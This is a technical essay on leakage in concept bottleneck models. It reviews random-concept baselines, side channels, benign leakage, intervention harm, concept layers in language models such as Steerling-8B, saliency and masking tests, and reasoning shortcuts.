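Suppose the image embedding $z$ has $d$ numbers and a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using $z$. The proposition is that a model with random concepts can still separate the classes, with high probability, once the number of concepts $R$ is proportional to $d$. For $R$ at least equal to $d$, a few lines of algebra show why. The scores are

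$$s = Cz$$

where each row of $C$ is a concept's embedding. With at least $d$ random rows, some matrix $C^{+}$ almost certainly undoes the multiplication, so that $C^{+}C$ leaves every $z$ unchanged. Any classifier $Wz$ on the embedding can then be rewritten to use only the concept scores:

$$Wz = (WC^{+})\,s$$

The two classifiers give the same outputs for every image. The argument doesn't depend on what the concepts mean, so with enough concepts, high accuracy is no evidence that their meanings contribute to the predictions. A list of concepts such as "striped wings" and "hooked beak" would be just as accurate if the names were replaced with nonsense.

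Experiments confirm that keeping the number of concepts well below $d$ does not guarantee safety from leakage. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that with 512 concepts, random words classified birds as accurately as attributes written by GPT-3. Wang and Paschke drew phrases of one to five words at random from a dictionary of about 500,000. On CIFAR-10, 64 such phrases gave 90% accuracy, close to the 94.6% of a classifier that used all 512 numbers in the embedding.

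A model that learns its concept encoder can have the same problem if the encoder is linear. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out that two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so the model can behave like an ordinary classifier on the image features. Their model's accuracy on 100 classes of photograph stayed above 85% when they replaced the concepts with terms from Roman law or random strings of letters.

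Their repair puts a nonlinear function between two layers of the encoder. With this change, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts began to matter. But accuracy with irrelevant concepts was still far above the 1% expected from guessing. Even with relevant concepts, the model reached only 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same image features. Training the final layer to imitate that classifier raised accuracy to 85.5%. Tapli and colleagues caution that nobody has yet checked whether this brings leakage back. A check seems essential because the imitated classifier never used concepts.

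### Hierarchies and limits on the number of concepts

Wang and Paschke replace the single list of concepts with a tree of small decisions. The first decision might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one might separate cats from dogs. Each decision has its own concepts, and a class's probability is the product of the branch probabilities leading to it, adjusted by a learned factor. By the second part of their proposition, random concepts can separate the classes at all $m$ decisions only if each decision has a number of them proportional to $d$, which multiplies the total number needed by $m$.

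They compared this design with flat models that used the same total number of concepts. The "random" columns show accuracy with dictionary phrases, and the "real" columns with concepts that a language model wrote for the task.

| Dataset | Flat, random | Flat, real | Tree, random | Tree, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
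| UCF101 actions | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| CUB birds | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

On CIFAR-10, real concepts improved on random phrases by 1.7 points in the flat model and 15.1 points in the tree, without any loss of accuracy. But the tree still reached 76.5% accuracy with random phrases on this ten-class task. With four times as many random concepts, one full set for each of its four decisions, it returned to about the flat model's accuracy. Deeper trees isolate concepts better but are less accurate, because each decision has fewer concepts available. The design also assumes that the classes form a sensible hierarchy.

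A simpler way to reduce leakage is to limit how many concepts a flat model may use. The Number of Effective Concepts, a measure from 2024, is the average number of concepts with nonzero weight per class. On CIFAR-10 it was about 57 for the flat models and 7 for the tree. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extend this measure in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* by counting the concepts that contribute to each decision. They recommend comparing models at the same count because a model that uses more concepts can leak more information. Their own design, which finds concepts inside a trained network and then names them, was more accurate than earlier designs at the same count.

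These counts can understate how many concepts a decision depends on. Suppose a tree gives "animal" 0.6 and "vehicle" 0.4. If cat gets 0.5 of the animal branch and truck gets 0.9 of the vehicle branch, truck wins by 0.36 to 0.30. If the vehicle concepts gave truck only 0.6, cat would win by 0.30 to 0.24. The vehicle concepts therefore decide whether the answer is "cat", although none of them is on the path to it. A flat model with five concepts per class has the same problem. Its classes also compete, so a decision among 200 classes could depend on up to 1,000 concepts.

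Limiting how many concepts a model uses also can't fix concept labels that already contain information about the class. De Santis and colleagues found leakage in a model whose automatic annotation depended on each image's class. If the annotator looks for "hooked beak" only in photographs of hawks, the label partly records whether the bird is a hawk.

A task may need only a few concepts. Yan and colleagues chose 16 attributes that matched the accuracy of 312 human-defined bird attributes. An auditor can therefore ask for accuracy at several list sizes, along with the accuracy of the same number of random words. If random words do nearly as well at the size the model uses, the model's accuracy can't support any claim about what its concepts mean.

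### Choosing among the repairs

| Method | What it closes | What it leaves open | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy and interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, independent | Graded scores and pressure from the label | Spare yes-or-no capacity | Falls, steeply if concepts are missing | Concepts unharmed; corrections help |
| Hard, averaged over dropout | Distance far from a concept's boundary | Uncertainty that tracks the label | Recovers only where uncertainty is informative | No results for either |
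| Hard, autoregressive | The same routes as hard | Concepts inferred from other concepts | Close to soft joint if the list is complete | More often all correct; corrections spread |
| Latent side channel | Pressure on named concepts to fill gaps | Unnamed information, which users can switch off | Matches soft joint | Concepts unharmed; corrections help |
| Mixed trees | Leakage outside marked leaves | Leakage inside them | Slightly above a hard tree without joint training | Concepts unharmed without joint training; corrections can mislead in marked leaves |
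| Information penalty | Score differences between images with the same concept value | Much of the leakage in complex photographs | Falls as the penalty rises | At most half a point lost; partial corrections work best |
| Nonlinear encoder | Collapse into one linear classifier | Irrelevant concepts still help | About 9 points below a linear classifier | No annotated concepts to test |
| Concept hierarchy or limit | Part of the benefit from random concepts | Graded scores and competing classes | Hierarchy matches flat models; strict limits cost more | No annotated concepts to test |

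If annotated concepts exist, a designer should train a hard, independent model first, because its accuracy shows roughly how accurate a model can be using only the named concepts. If that accuracy is good enough, she can keep that model, or use the autoregressive version when concepts are strongly related and users will correct them. If it isn't, adding the missing concepts is the only remedy that raises accuracy and keeps the explanation complete.

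A practitioner who needs graded scores can increase the information penalty until her model no longer clearly beats the hard model. If accuracy still matters more to her than a full explanation, a side channel or a mixed tree at least lets her see where the extra information enters. Researchers disagree about whether to allow any leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues for keeping some.

Without annotated concepts, the designer can't run any of the tests that need true concept values. In that case, the designer should use a nonlinear encoder or a hierarchy, keep the concept list short, and publish the model's accuracy with random words in place of the concepts alongside its accuracy with the real ones.

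## Deciding whether to allow information outside the named concepts

Suppose a designer's hard, independent model is too inaccurate and she can't afford to annotate more concepts. She can either accept the errors or let the model use information that its readout doesn't show. Espinosa Zarlenga argues for using the extra information in a position paper at ICML 2026.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that practical concept models need some leakage, and that researchers should try to control it instead of eliminating it. The first premise is that real concept lists are usually incomplete, which limits the accuracy of any model without leakage. Getting concepts from a language model instead of annotators doesn't solve this, because the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and general-purpose language models may lack concepts from specialized fields. The second premise,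 based on user studies, is that people strongly dislike giving up accuracy for interpretability.

### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localization. Both assume that each concept's representation $\hat C_i$ divides into a part $\bar C_i$ that an intervention overwrites and a residual $R_i$ that it does not change. In a model with a side channel, the side channel is the residual. $R$ denotes all the residuals together, and the subscript $-i$ denotes every concept except $i$.

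Sufficiency means that the residual holds all the information about the label that the image contains and the true concepts lack:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

Localization means that the overwritable part of a concept adds as much information about the label, given the rest of the bottleneck, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts:

$$I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

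Suppose there are four treatments for a painful knee, and the right one depends on whether the knee has bone spurs and whether it is infected. Half of all knees have spurs and half are infected, independently, so the treatment has an entropy of 2 bits. Only bone spurs are on the concept list. If the residual encodes infection, it supplies one bit and the spur score supplies the other, so sufficiency and localization both hold. If the residual encodes the treatment itself, sufficiency still holds, but localization fails because the spur score adds no further information. Correcting the spur score may then have no effect.

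Localization therefore rules out a side channel that simply copies the label. But even in the ideal case, half of the information about the treatment comes from an unnamed part of the model, so leakage that is benign by this definition can still hide a lot.

### Training with every concept set to its true value

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint training loss. For each training image, the model computes its concepts and residual as usual. The training procedure then overwrites every concept with its true value, keeps the residual, and penalizes the model if it predicts the wrong label:

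$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

A short derivation connects this loss to sufficiency. If the label predictor can represent the true probabilities, the lowest average loss it can reach is the uncertainty about the label that remains once it knows the true concepts and the residual:

$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C)$$

The data fix $H(Y\mid C)$, so training can reduce the loss only by increasing $I(Y;R\mid C)$, which is the quantity that matters for sufficiency. The derivation assumes that after an intervention the bottleneck contains exactly the true concepts and a separate residual, so it can't show that training produces this separation.

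Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. When training supplies the true concepts in fixed positions, it is simpler for the label predictor to use them there and for the residual to carry only the missing information than for the residual to encode the concepts again.

An experiment with an otherwise ordinary network supports this. Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote some neurons near the network's output with true concept values during training, without penalizing wrong concept predictions. The neurons came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, and correcting them raised the network's label accuracy.

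### The evidence on birds

The main experiment used 22 concepts from 7 of the 28 concept groups in the CUB bird dataset. The leaky model was a hybrid, with 500 unnamed activations alongside the 22 concept scores. With the new loss, it identified 73.31% of birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained model without a side channel. The two models predicted the concepts nearly equally well, with average AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. The hybrid also responded better to interventions. Without the new loss, a hybrid of this size hardly improved when users corrected its concepts.

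Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the hybrid used the concepts as the baseline did. The check compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in each model's linear label predictor. On average, the hybrid and the baseline shared 4.31 of the five. Two baselines trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the new loss shared 2.01 with the baseline. Five inputs drawn at random from the hybrid's 522 would share about 0.05 with the baseline's five.

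Where a model stores the extra information also matters. On an animal dataset with only 9 of its 85 concepts, the new loss made jointly trained models with ordinary soft scores more accurate than the independent baseline. But their accuracy fell as users began to correct concepts, because each correction erased the extra information in the score. Hybrid and concept embedding models keep that information when a concept is corrected, and with the new loss they responded well to corrections.

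These results show that leakage doesn't necessarily make interventions useless. They are less decisive about accuracy, since the baseline had only 22 concepts and did badly for that reason. The hard model that Havasi and colleagues tested reached 79.5% accuracy with all 112 concepts. Their setup was different, but the comparison suggests that a designer who can annotate more concepts may recover most of the lost accuracy without a side channel.

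### What the evidence means for an audit

The gain of about 26 points comes from information that no named concept records. The intervention results show this most clearly, because after several corrections the hybrid was already more accurate than the baseline was with all 22 true concepts. The true concepts alone don't support that accuracy, so the extra accuracy must come from other information in the image, most likely through the 500 unnamed activations.

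Comparing the weights doesn't show how much influence the unnamed activations have. Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 1 and 500 unnamed activations each have a weight of 0.1. The five largest weights all belong to concepts. But if all the inputs vary independently and by the same amount, the 500 small contributions together vary as much as the five large ones, since 0.1 × √500 and √5 are both about 2.24. The unnamed activations also have no fixed scale, so a small weight may multiply a large number.

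A model that responds well to interventions uses its concepts, but it may also use other information. In the experiment with the ordinary network, training made the network respond to corrections while leaving it free to use hundreds of other neurons.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the critics' claim is unfalsifiable because they never specify a measure by which a leaky model is less interpretable. But Parisini and colleagues do define a concept model as interpretable if a person can trace its output uniquely to the levels of its named concepts. Anyone can test this by holding the concepts fixed, changing the side channel and seeing whether the output changes. A hybrid that gains 26 points from its side channel would fail this test for many images.

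The position paper also argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. I think this confuses the correct label with the prediction. If a model uses only bone spurs, they can't explain why a knee needs antibiotics, but they fully explain why the model recommended rest. Even if the recommendation is bad, the auditor can see where it came from.

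Leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, which are accidental patterns in the training data, such as a word printed on x-rays from one type of machine. Espinosa Zarlenga calls concerns about shortcuts legitimate but doesn't try to answer them, because any neural network can learn shortcuts and other researchers already study the problem. That is a fair limit on the paper's scope, but an auditor still has to address the problem, because ruling out shortcuts is often the reason for choosing a concept model.

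The definition of benign leakage does not exclude the printed word, because $I(Y;X\mid C)$ includes everything in the image that helps predict the label once the concepts are known. If the word adds predictive information that nothing else in the image provides, a residual that omits it is not sufficient. Training for sufficiency therefore favors a side channel that encodes the word.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

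Verghese and colleagues later tested whether benign leakage makes interventions safe. Their team includes people from both sides of the dispute, Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a co-author of the paper by Parisini and colleagues, so its test isn't an independent check on either side.

They define intervention harm as the rise in average label loss after someone corrects a set $S$ of concepts. If $\mathcal R_S$ is the loss after those corrections and $\mathcal R_\varnothing$ is the loss before any, then

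$$\eta(S)=\mathcal R_S-\mathcal R_\varnothing$$

A positive value means the corrections made predictions worse. The new training loss covers only the case where $S$ contains every concept, but a radiologist with 50 concepts on her screen will probably correct two or three.

Verghese and colleagues prove that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. For instance, suppose the model in the knee example gets bone spurs wrong in 1% of cases, and its residual records whether infection and the model's own spur score differ, rather than infection itself. The label predictor can combine the residual with the spur score to recover infection correctly every time, even when the spur score is wrong.

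Now a radiologist corrects a wrong spur score, but the residual does not change. The label predictor combines the corrected score with a residual computed for the old one, so it gets spurs right and infection wrong. The share of wrong treatments is still 1%, but the errors now concern infection instead of spurs. If missing an infection is 1,000 times as harmful as a spur error, the correction does great harm. Localization holds exactly in this example, and the residual falls short of sufficiency by only about 0.08 bits.

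The harm can be arbitrarily large only because the loss assigned to an error can be. If each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, correcting a concept that is wrong in 1% of cases can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. Espinosa Zarlenga had also acknowledged that no property of the concept representations can guarantee useful interventions, because the label predictor matters too. The proof shows how much harm a correction can do when the predictor has adapted to the model's own mistakes.

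Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 per-image annotations and trained three hybrids on each set. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Without the intervention loss $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198. With it, the average label loss fell by 0.0019, as the position paper would predict. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point.

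Most of this harm was small. At the worst point in a sequence, the loss averaged 0.0054 above its starting value, about a quarter of the harm that full correction did in the untreated model. But these figures are averages over images, so a few images could have been harmed much more.

Verghese and colleagues suggest that partial corrections create combinations of values that the label predictor rarely met in training, such as a corrected wing color alongside a residual computed for the wrong one. Their remedy is another loss, which penalizes any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

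$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S\big)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the label loss for one image after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Training draws $S$ and $i$ at random, because 50 concepts can form more than a quadrillion sets. With both losses, the average worst-point harm fell to 0.0004 and the share of orders with a harmful step fell to 51.4%. The remaining risk may differ in practice, since users don't choose concepts at random.

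Label accuracy stayed close to 78% in all three versions. Average squared error on the concepts rose from 0.1410 to 0.1558 with $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ and was 0.1461 with both losses, so the training made the concept predictions somewhat less accurate.

The harm also tended to be greater when the 50 concepts left more of the label unexplained. In a separate simulation, Verghese and colleagues varied how much the label depended on concepts missing from the list. Greater dependence again led to more harm from full correction and more harmful correction orders. Interventions are therefore least reliable when the label depends heavily on missing concepts, which is also when the case for a side channel is strongest.

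Neither loss reduces reliance on the side channel. Saralajew and colleagues found that the recorded concepts for a photograph identify its species only about 37% of the time. A model that reaches 78% with 50 such concepts must get much of its accuracy from information outside them.

### Measuring reliance on a side channel

Debot and Marra point out that encouraging a model to use its concepts is a weaker goal than discouraging it from using anything else. They also distinguish between following how a model combines its inputs and knowing what those inputs mean, either of which might be called "interpretable". Suppose a side channel consists of one neuron that encodes the label, and a linear layer passes it straight to the output. Anyone can follow that calculation, but it doesn't explain how the model arrived at the label.

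Their Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of labels that stay the same with the side channel switched off, depends on how an auditor switches it off. Setting it to zero may give the label predictor an input it has never seen, so some predictions may change for that reason alone. Debot and Marra instead average the output over side-channel values from the training images:

$$p(\bar y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z}p(c\mid x)\,p(z)\,p(y\mid c,z)$$

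In normal use, the middle factor is $p(z\mid x)$, the distribution of the side channel's value $z$ for this image. Replacing it with $p(z)$ removes all the side channel's information about the image but keeps $z$ in its usual range.

The drop in accuracy when the side channel is switched off sets an upper limit on the score. If switching off the 500 activations reduced the hybrid bird model's accuracy from 73.31% to the baseline's 47.61%, its label would change for at least 25.7% of images, so the score could not exceed 74.3%. But a small drop in accuracy doesn't guarantee a high score, because two modes that are each 80% accurate can disagree on 40% of images if they make their mistakes on different ones. Developers who report only accuracy with and without a side channel may therefore greatly understate how often it changes the answer.

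A low score can result from an inflexible label predictor rather than from missing concepts. For example, a linear predictor can't represent the rule "exactly one of two concepts is present" from the concepts alone. It can if a side channel records whether both are present, even though the named concepts already determine this. To identify such cases, an auditor can try to predict the side channel's content from the true concepts and, if this succeeds, replace the label predictor with a more flexible one.

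Designers can also limit a model's reliance on the side channel during training. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes CREAM, a model trained with the whole side channel switched off for randomly chosen examples. The label predictor has to learn to work without the channel, and users can switch it off later without giving the model an unfamiliar input. In tests, the side channel mainly helped with classes that the concepts couldn't predict.

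CREAM's side channel passes only one number per class, but that is enough to determine the label. Random switching doesn't guarantee that the model relies mainly on its concepts when the side channel is on, so the auditor still has to measure how often its predictions differ with the channel on and off.

### Language models with concept layers

Designers have started to build concept layers into language models, where no list could name everything that affects the next word. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a design that places such a layer just before the output. An ordinary language model turns a text into a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, and computes a score for each possible next token from it. Tokens are words or pieces of words. In the new design, the hidden state $h$ first determines how strongly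 each concept is present, and the model then builds a replacement for $h$ from the concepts:

$$\bar h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j$$

The $k_i$ are the strengths of known concepts, such as "legal" or "apology", that are labelled in the training data. The $u_j$ are the strengths of concepts that the model learns without labels, and $K_i$ and $U_j$ are learned vectors. Because the rest of the calculation is linear, each token's score is an exact sum of contributions from individual concepts.

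Ismail and colleagues write that every prediction must go through concepts, but these include unlabeled ones. The unlabeled concepts are trained to reproduce whatever remains of $h$ after subtracting the contribution of the true known concepts, so they act as a side channel even though they are called concepts.

The known concepts have room for extra information as well. Their labels apply to a passage and not to a single token, and training checks only whether a concept appears somewhere in the passage:

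$$P_{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-p_t)$$

If "legal" is present in a passage of 20 tokens, a strength of 0.99 at any one of them satisfies the label equally well. The choice of token could carry up to 4.3 bits that the label doesn't constrain. Some of this information is legitimate, since legal language does occur in particular places, but the training can't separate that part from the rest.

The version that the researchers' company released in February 2026 has an additional part. The announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes about 33,000 known concepts, about 100,000 discovered ones and a residual for whatever remains. The model has 8 billion parameters and, on the company's benchmarks, outperformed LLaMA2-7B, an older model of similar size, with less training compute.

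Guide Labs reports in a post that known and discovered concepts together account for over 84% of the contribution to each token. The post doesn't include a separate figure for known concepts, whose names were fixed before training, so their share could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the total.

Concepts can supply a high share of the winning score without deciding the output. Suppose they contribute 8.4 to the score of "approve" and 8.4 to that of "deny", while the residual adds 1.6 to "approve" and nothing to "deny". Concepts supply 84% of the winning score, but because they contribute equally to both tokens, the residual alone makes the model choose "approve". An audit therefore needs to measure how much each part contributes to the difference between the leading tokens' scores.

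Guide Labs also removed the residual and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is useful evidence that the model doesn't need it for those tasks. But the test left the discovered concepts in place, and a benchmark score can stay the same while individual answers change. The company's software documentation lists a term called epsilon, apparently this residual, which Guide Labs describes as a "small correction term". That description should be more precise, because the residual may supply up to 16% of the contribution.

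People can name discovered concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. These findings make the model easier to study and show why unnamed concepts need checking. In a model that screens job applications, a concept that detects British spelling could act as a proxy for nationality.

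Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes fixing harmful outputs by finding and suppressing the concepts behind them. In one example, Guide Labs steers the model away from giving instructions for making explosives. Suppression is reliable only if the same information doesn't reach the output through a discovered concept or the residual. To check this, a tester would need to suppress the concept, reword the request in many ways and see whether the behavior returns.

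### What developers should disclose about a side channel

Whether to allow a side channel depends on what the model is for. If an expert makes the final decision and mainly wants accurate suggestions that she can correct, Espinosa Zarlenga makes a good case for one. If the model has to show that a decision rested only on approved factors, a side channel defeats that purpose, and the designer should accept lower accuracy or add more concepts.

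A developer who allows information outside the named concepts should describe every path from the input to the output that has no name fixed in advance, including discovered concepts, the vectors in concept embedding models and anything called a residual. The description should state the size of each path and any training that limited its use.

It is best to compare three accuracy figures: the model's with its side channel on, the model's with the side channel off, and that of a hard, independent model trained on the same concepts. If the model is much less accurate than the hard model when its side channel is off, it has learned to use its concepts poorly, and its concept-only answers are a bad guide to what can be predicted from the concepts.

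The developer should also report how often individual outputs change when the side channel is off, how the test replaced the channel's content and how many cases the test used. The rate of change should be broken down by class and by any group of people the decisions affect. If 5% of labels change across 200 equally common species, the changes could be spread across all the species or could affect every photograph of ten of them. For a language model, the developer should report separate figures for known concepts, discovered concepts and the residual.

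A developer should publish intervention results after one, two and three corrections, made in the order users are likely to make them, and say how often a correct change made the prediction worse.

Finally, the software can compute the answer with and without the side channel for every case and alert the user when the two differ. A radiologist would then know that the named concepts alone would have led to a different grade for the knee. When the answers agree, the side channel may still have affected the model's confidence, so the display should show both probabilities.

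## Checking what a named concept responds to

Suppose a model learns to recognize bone spurs from the x-rays of two clinics. A specialist clinic stamps a marker on every x-ray, and nearly all its patients have spurs. The other clinic uses no marker and sees few patients with spurs. After training, the unit labeled "bone spur" outputs 1 if the marker is present and 0 if it isn't, whatever the bone looks like. The table shows how it does on 1,000 x-rays, half of them with spurs, in three settings:

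| Test x-rays | Marker and spurs agree | Marker and spurs disagree | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same two clinics | 960 | 40 | 96% |
| From a hospital that stamps x-rays at random | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| After the specialist clinic drops the marker and the other clinic adopts it | 40 | 960 | 4% |

In the first setting, none of the earlier tests would detect a problem. Rounding the unit's output changes nothing because it is already binary. Suppose that spurs predict severity 75% of the time, as in the earlier knee example, and that the marker has no other connection to severity. The unit then provides 0.16 bits of information about severity, less than the 0.19 bits that true spurs provide, so there is no excess to measure as leakage. The intervention test finds no problem either, because replacing the unit's output with the true value raises label accuracy from 73% to 75%.

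### Saliency maps and their weaknesses

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tried to find out which parts of an image a concept score depends on. They used saliency maps, which give each pixel a number for its influence on the score. One of their methods, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, such as random noise, and adds up the score's sensitivity to pixel $i$ along a straight path to the real image $x$:

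$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg with every method tested. The models had predicted the concepts correctly in all these images.

Independently trained models had the same problem as jointly trained ones, even though independent training had prevented leakage in a separate experiment on grading knee arthritis with a single concept. In that experiment, jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, far below the 0.59 to 0.80 of a predictor given the true concept, while independently trained models had errors close to that predictor's. Preventing leakage therefore doesn't ensure that a concept depends on the right part of the image.

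Saliency maps are weak evidence by themselves. Margeloiu and colleagues showed only a few examples and suspect that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept models. Other researchers have found such maps fragile in ordinary networks. If a map spreads over the whole bird, the cause may be an imprecise mapping method rather than the model.

A more direct test is to remove the relevant part and see whether the score falls. Huang, Song and colleagues did this for a bird with a gray forehead in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). The saliency map highlighted the bird's underside, and removing the head lowered the probability of "gray forehead" only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

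They also measured how often a box of 90 by 90 pixels, centered on the strongest point of a concept's map, contained the right body part. For standard concept bottleneck models, it did so 11.7% to 26.2% of the time, depending on the underlying network. If the images had the usual width of 224 pixels, the box covered about 16% of the area, so the lowest scores are no better than chance.

### Hiding parts of the image

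Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, hid image regions systematically. They compared the average change in a concept's score when they hid its own region with the change when they hid the region of an unrelated concept. The synthetic images contained triangles and squares whose positions varied independently, and COCO is a collection of everyday scenes:

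| Images | Model | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | Standard CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| COCO | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB birds | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB birds | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |

The standard model passes the test on the synthetic shapes but fails it on birds, where hiding the tail affects the "tail color" concept barely more than hiding something else does.

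A model can pass this test and still be vulnerable to an attacker. When Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes outside a concept's region, they could completely reverse the same standard model's scores for the synthetic shapes. The concept embedding model was less vulnerable (0.724 against 1.000), and they suggest that such models may reduce the problem. The masking results are evidence against this, because hiding an unrelated shape changed the concept embedding model's scores almost as much as hiding the right one.

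A network can often predict a concept without using the relevant part at all. Raman and colleagues consider $s$ values of other concepts, each of which predicts the concept with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of images. By their theorem, a predictor that uses only those other concepts can have an error no greater than

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and ten such values, the error is below 5%. This bound holds only if the values occur independently, because ten copies of one concept help no more than one. Still, it explains why high concept accuracy is poor evidence when concepts are strongly related.

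The usual bird labels are an extreme case, because every photograph of a species has the same concept values. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with what annotators recorded for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that reported exactly what the annotators recorded would score about 82% on these labels, yet standard models score about 95%. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, but a model can't score that high without inferring concepts that the photograph doesn't show.

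Saralajew and colleagues also located concepts without a saliency map. They trained a network that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the patch with the highest score shows where the evidence came from. With species-level labels, the patch was close to the right body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network was using the head, which helps to identify the species, to predict concepts about the rest of the bird.

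Saralajew and colleagues confirmed this by blurring the relevant part of the image. Scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, but other scores fell by only 0.135. In a concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user could see almost the same concepts next to a different species.

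### Better labels and more varied examples

These failures can be avoided. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the bird labels caused them. They made images of three playing cards, with one concept for each card in the deck and the poker hand as the label. When the cards appeared in many combinations, 70% to 80% of the positive saliency for most concepts fell on the right card. For an ordinary network, the share was 30% to 40%, close to the third expected by chance.

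They then gave every image of a poker hand the same three cards. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than before, but for most concepts the saliency no longer fell on the right card. The two of hearts and the four of hearts, for example, appeared only together, so the model could predict both correctly without telling them apart.

The results on real chest x-rays were less clear. With labels for individual images, the saliency maps differed between findings and often matched the areas that radiologists had outlined. But even for the best concepts, less than 40% of the saliency fell inside those areas. Furby and colleagues also relied on saliency maps, so the usual doubts about such maps apply to their encouraging results.

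The patch-based network gives similar evidence without saliency maps. When Saralajew and colleagues trained it on per-photograph labels, its success rate rose from 18% to 46% for body concepts and fell from 80% to 59% for head concepts. It still found the tail only 8% of the time and the leg 4%.

Architecture and training can also help. Huang and colleagues built a model that predicts concepts from separate parts of the image and trained it to keep its internal features aligned with image positions. It scored 42.4% to 70.5% on their box test, and its label accuracy was one to three points higher than standard models'. Part of the gain on the box test may come from the measurement, because they used a saliency method to locate concepts in the standard models but used internal maps in their own. Those maps rely on stored prototypes, and matching image patches to prototypes raises similar problems.

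### Right answers from wrong concepts

Concept labels are often missing, and the model then has to work out its concepts from the task labels alone. Suppose a model sees two handwritten digits, reads each one and reports whether their sum is odd or even. It has learned to read every digit $d$ as $9-d$:

| Digits shown | Model's reading | True sum | Model's sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 6 and 5 | 7 | 11 | Odd |
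| 2 and 8 | 7 and 1 | 10 | 8 | Even |
| 5 and 5 | 4 and 4 | 10 | 8 | Even |

The model misreads every digit $d$ as $9-d$, but it always gives the right answer because its sum is $18-(a+b)$, which is odd exactly when $a+b$ is odd. Leakage measures do not detect this error, because $d$ can be recovered from $9-d$, so both carry the same information.

This is a reasoning shortcut. As *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) defines it, a model takes a shortcut if it fits the training labels as well as any model could, but its concept probabilities differ from the true ones:

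$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\max_{\theta'}\mathcal L(\theta')\quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(C\mid X)\neq p^*(C\mid X)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the average log probability that the model gives to the correct label. More training on the same labels can't fix the problem, because the loss is already as low as it can be.

Shortcuts can vastly outnumber the correct solution. In the odd-or-even task, a reading works for every pair if it keeps the parity of every digit or reverses the parity of every digit. In either case, each of the ten digits has five possible readings, so $2\times5^{10}$, or about 19.5 million, readings always give the right answer, but only one of them identifies every digit correctly.

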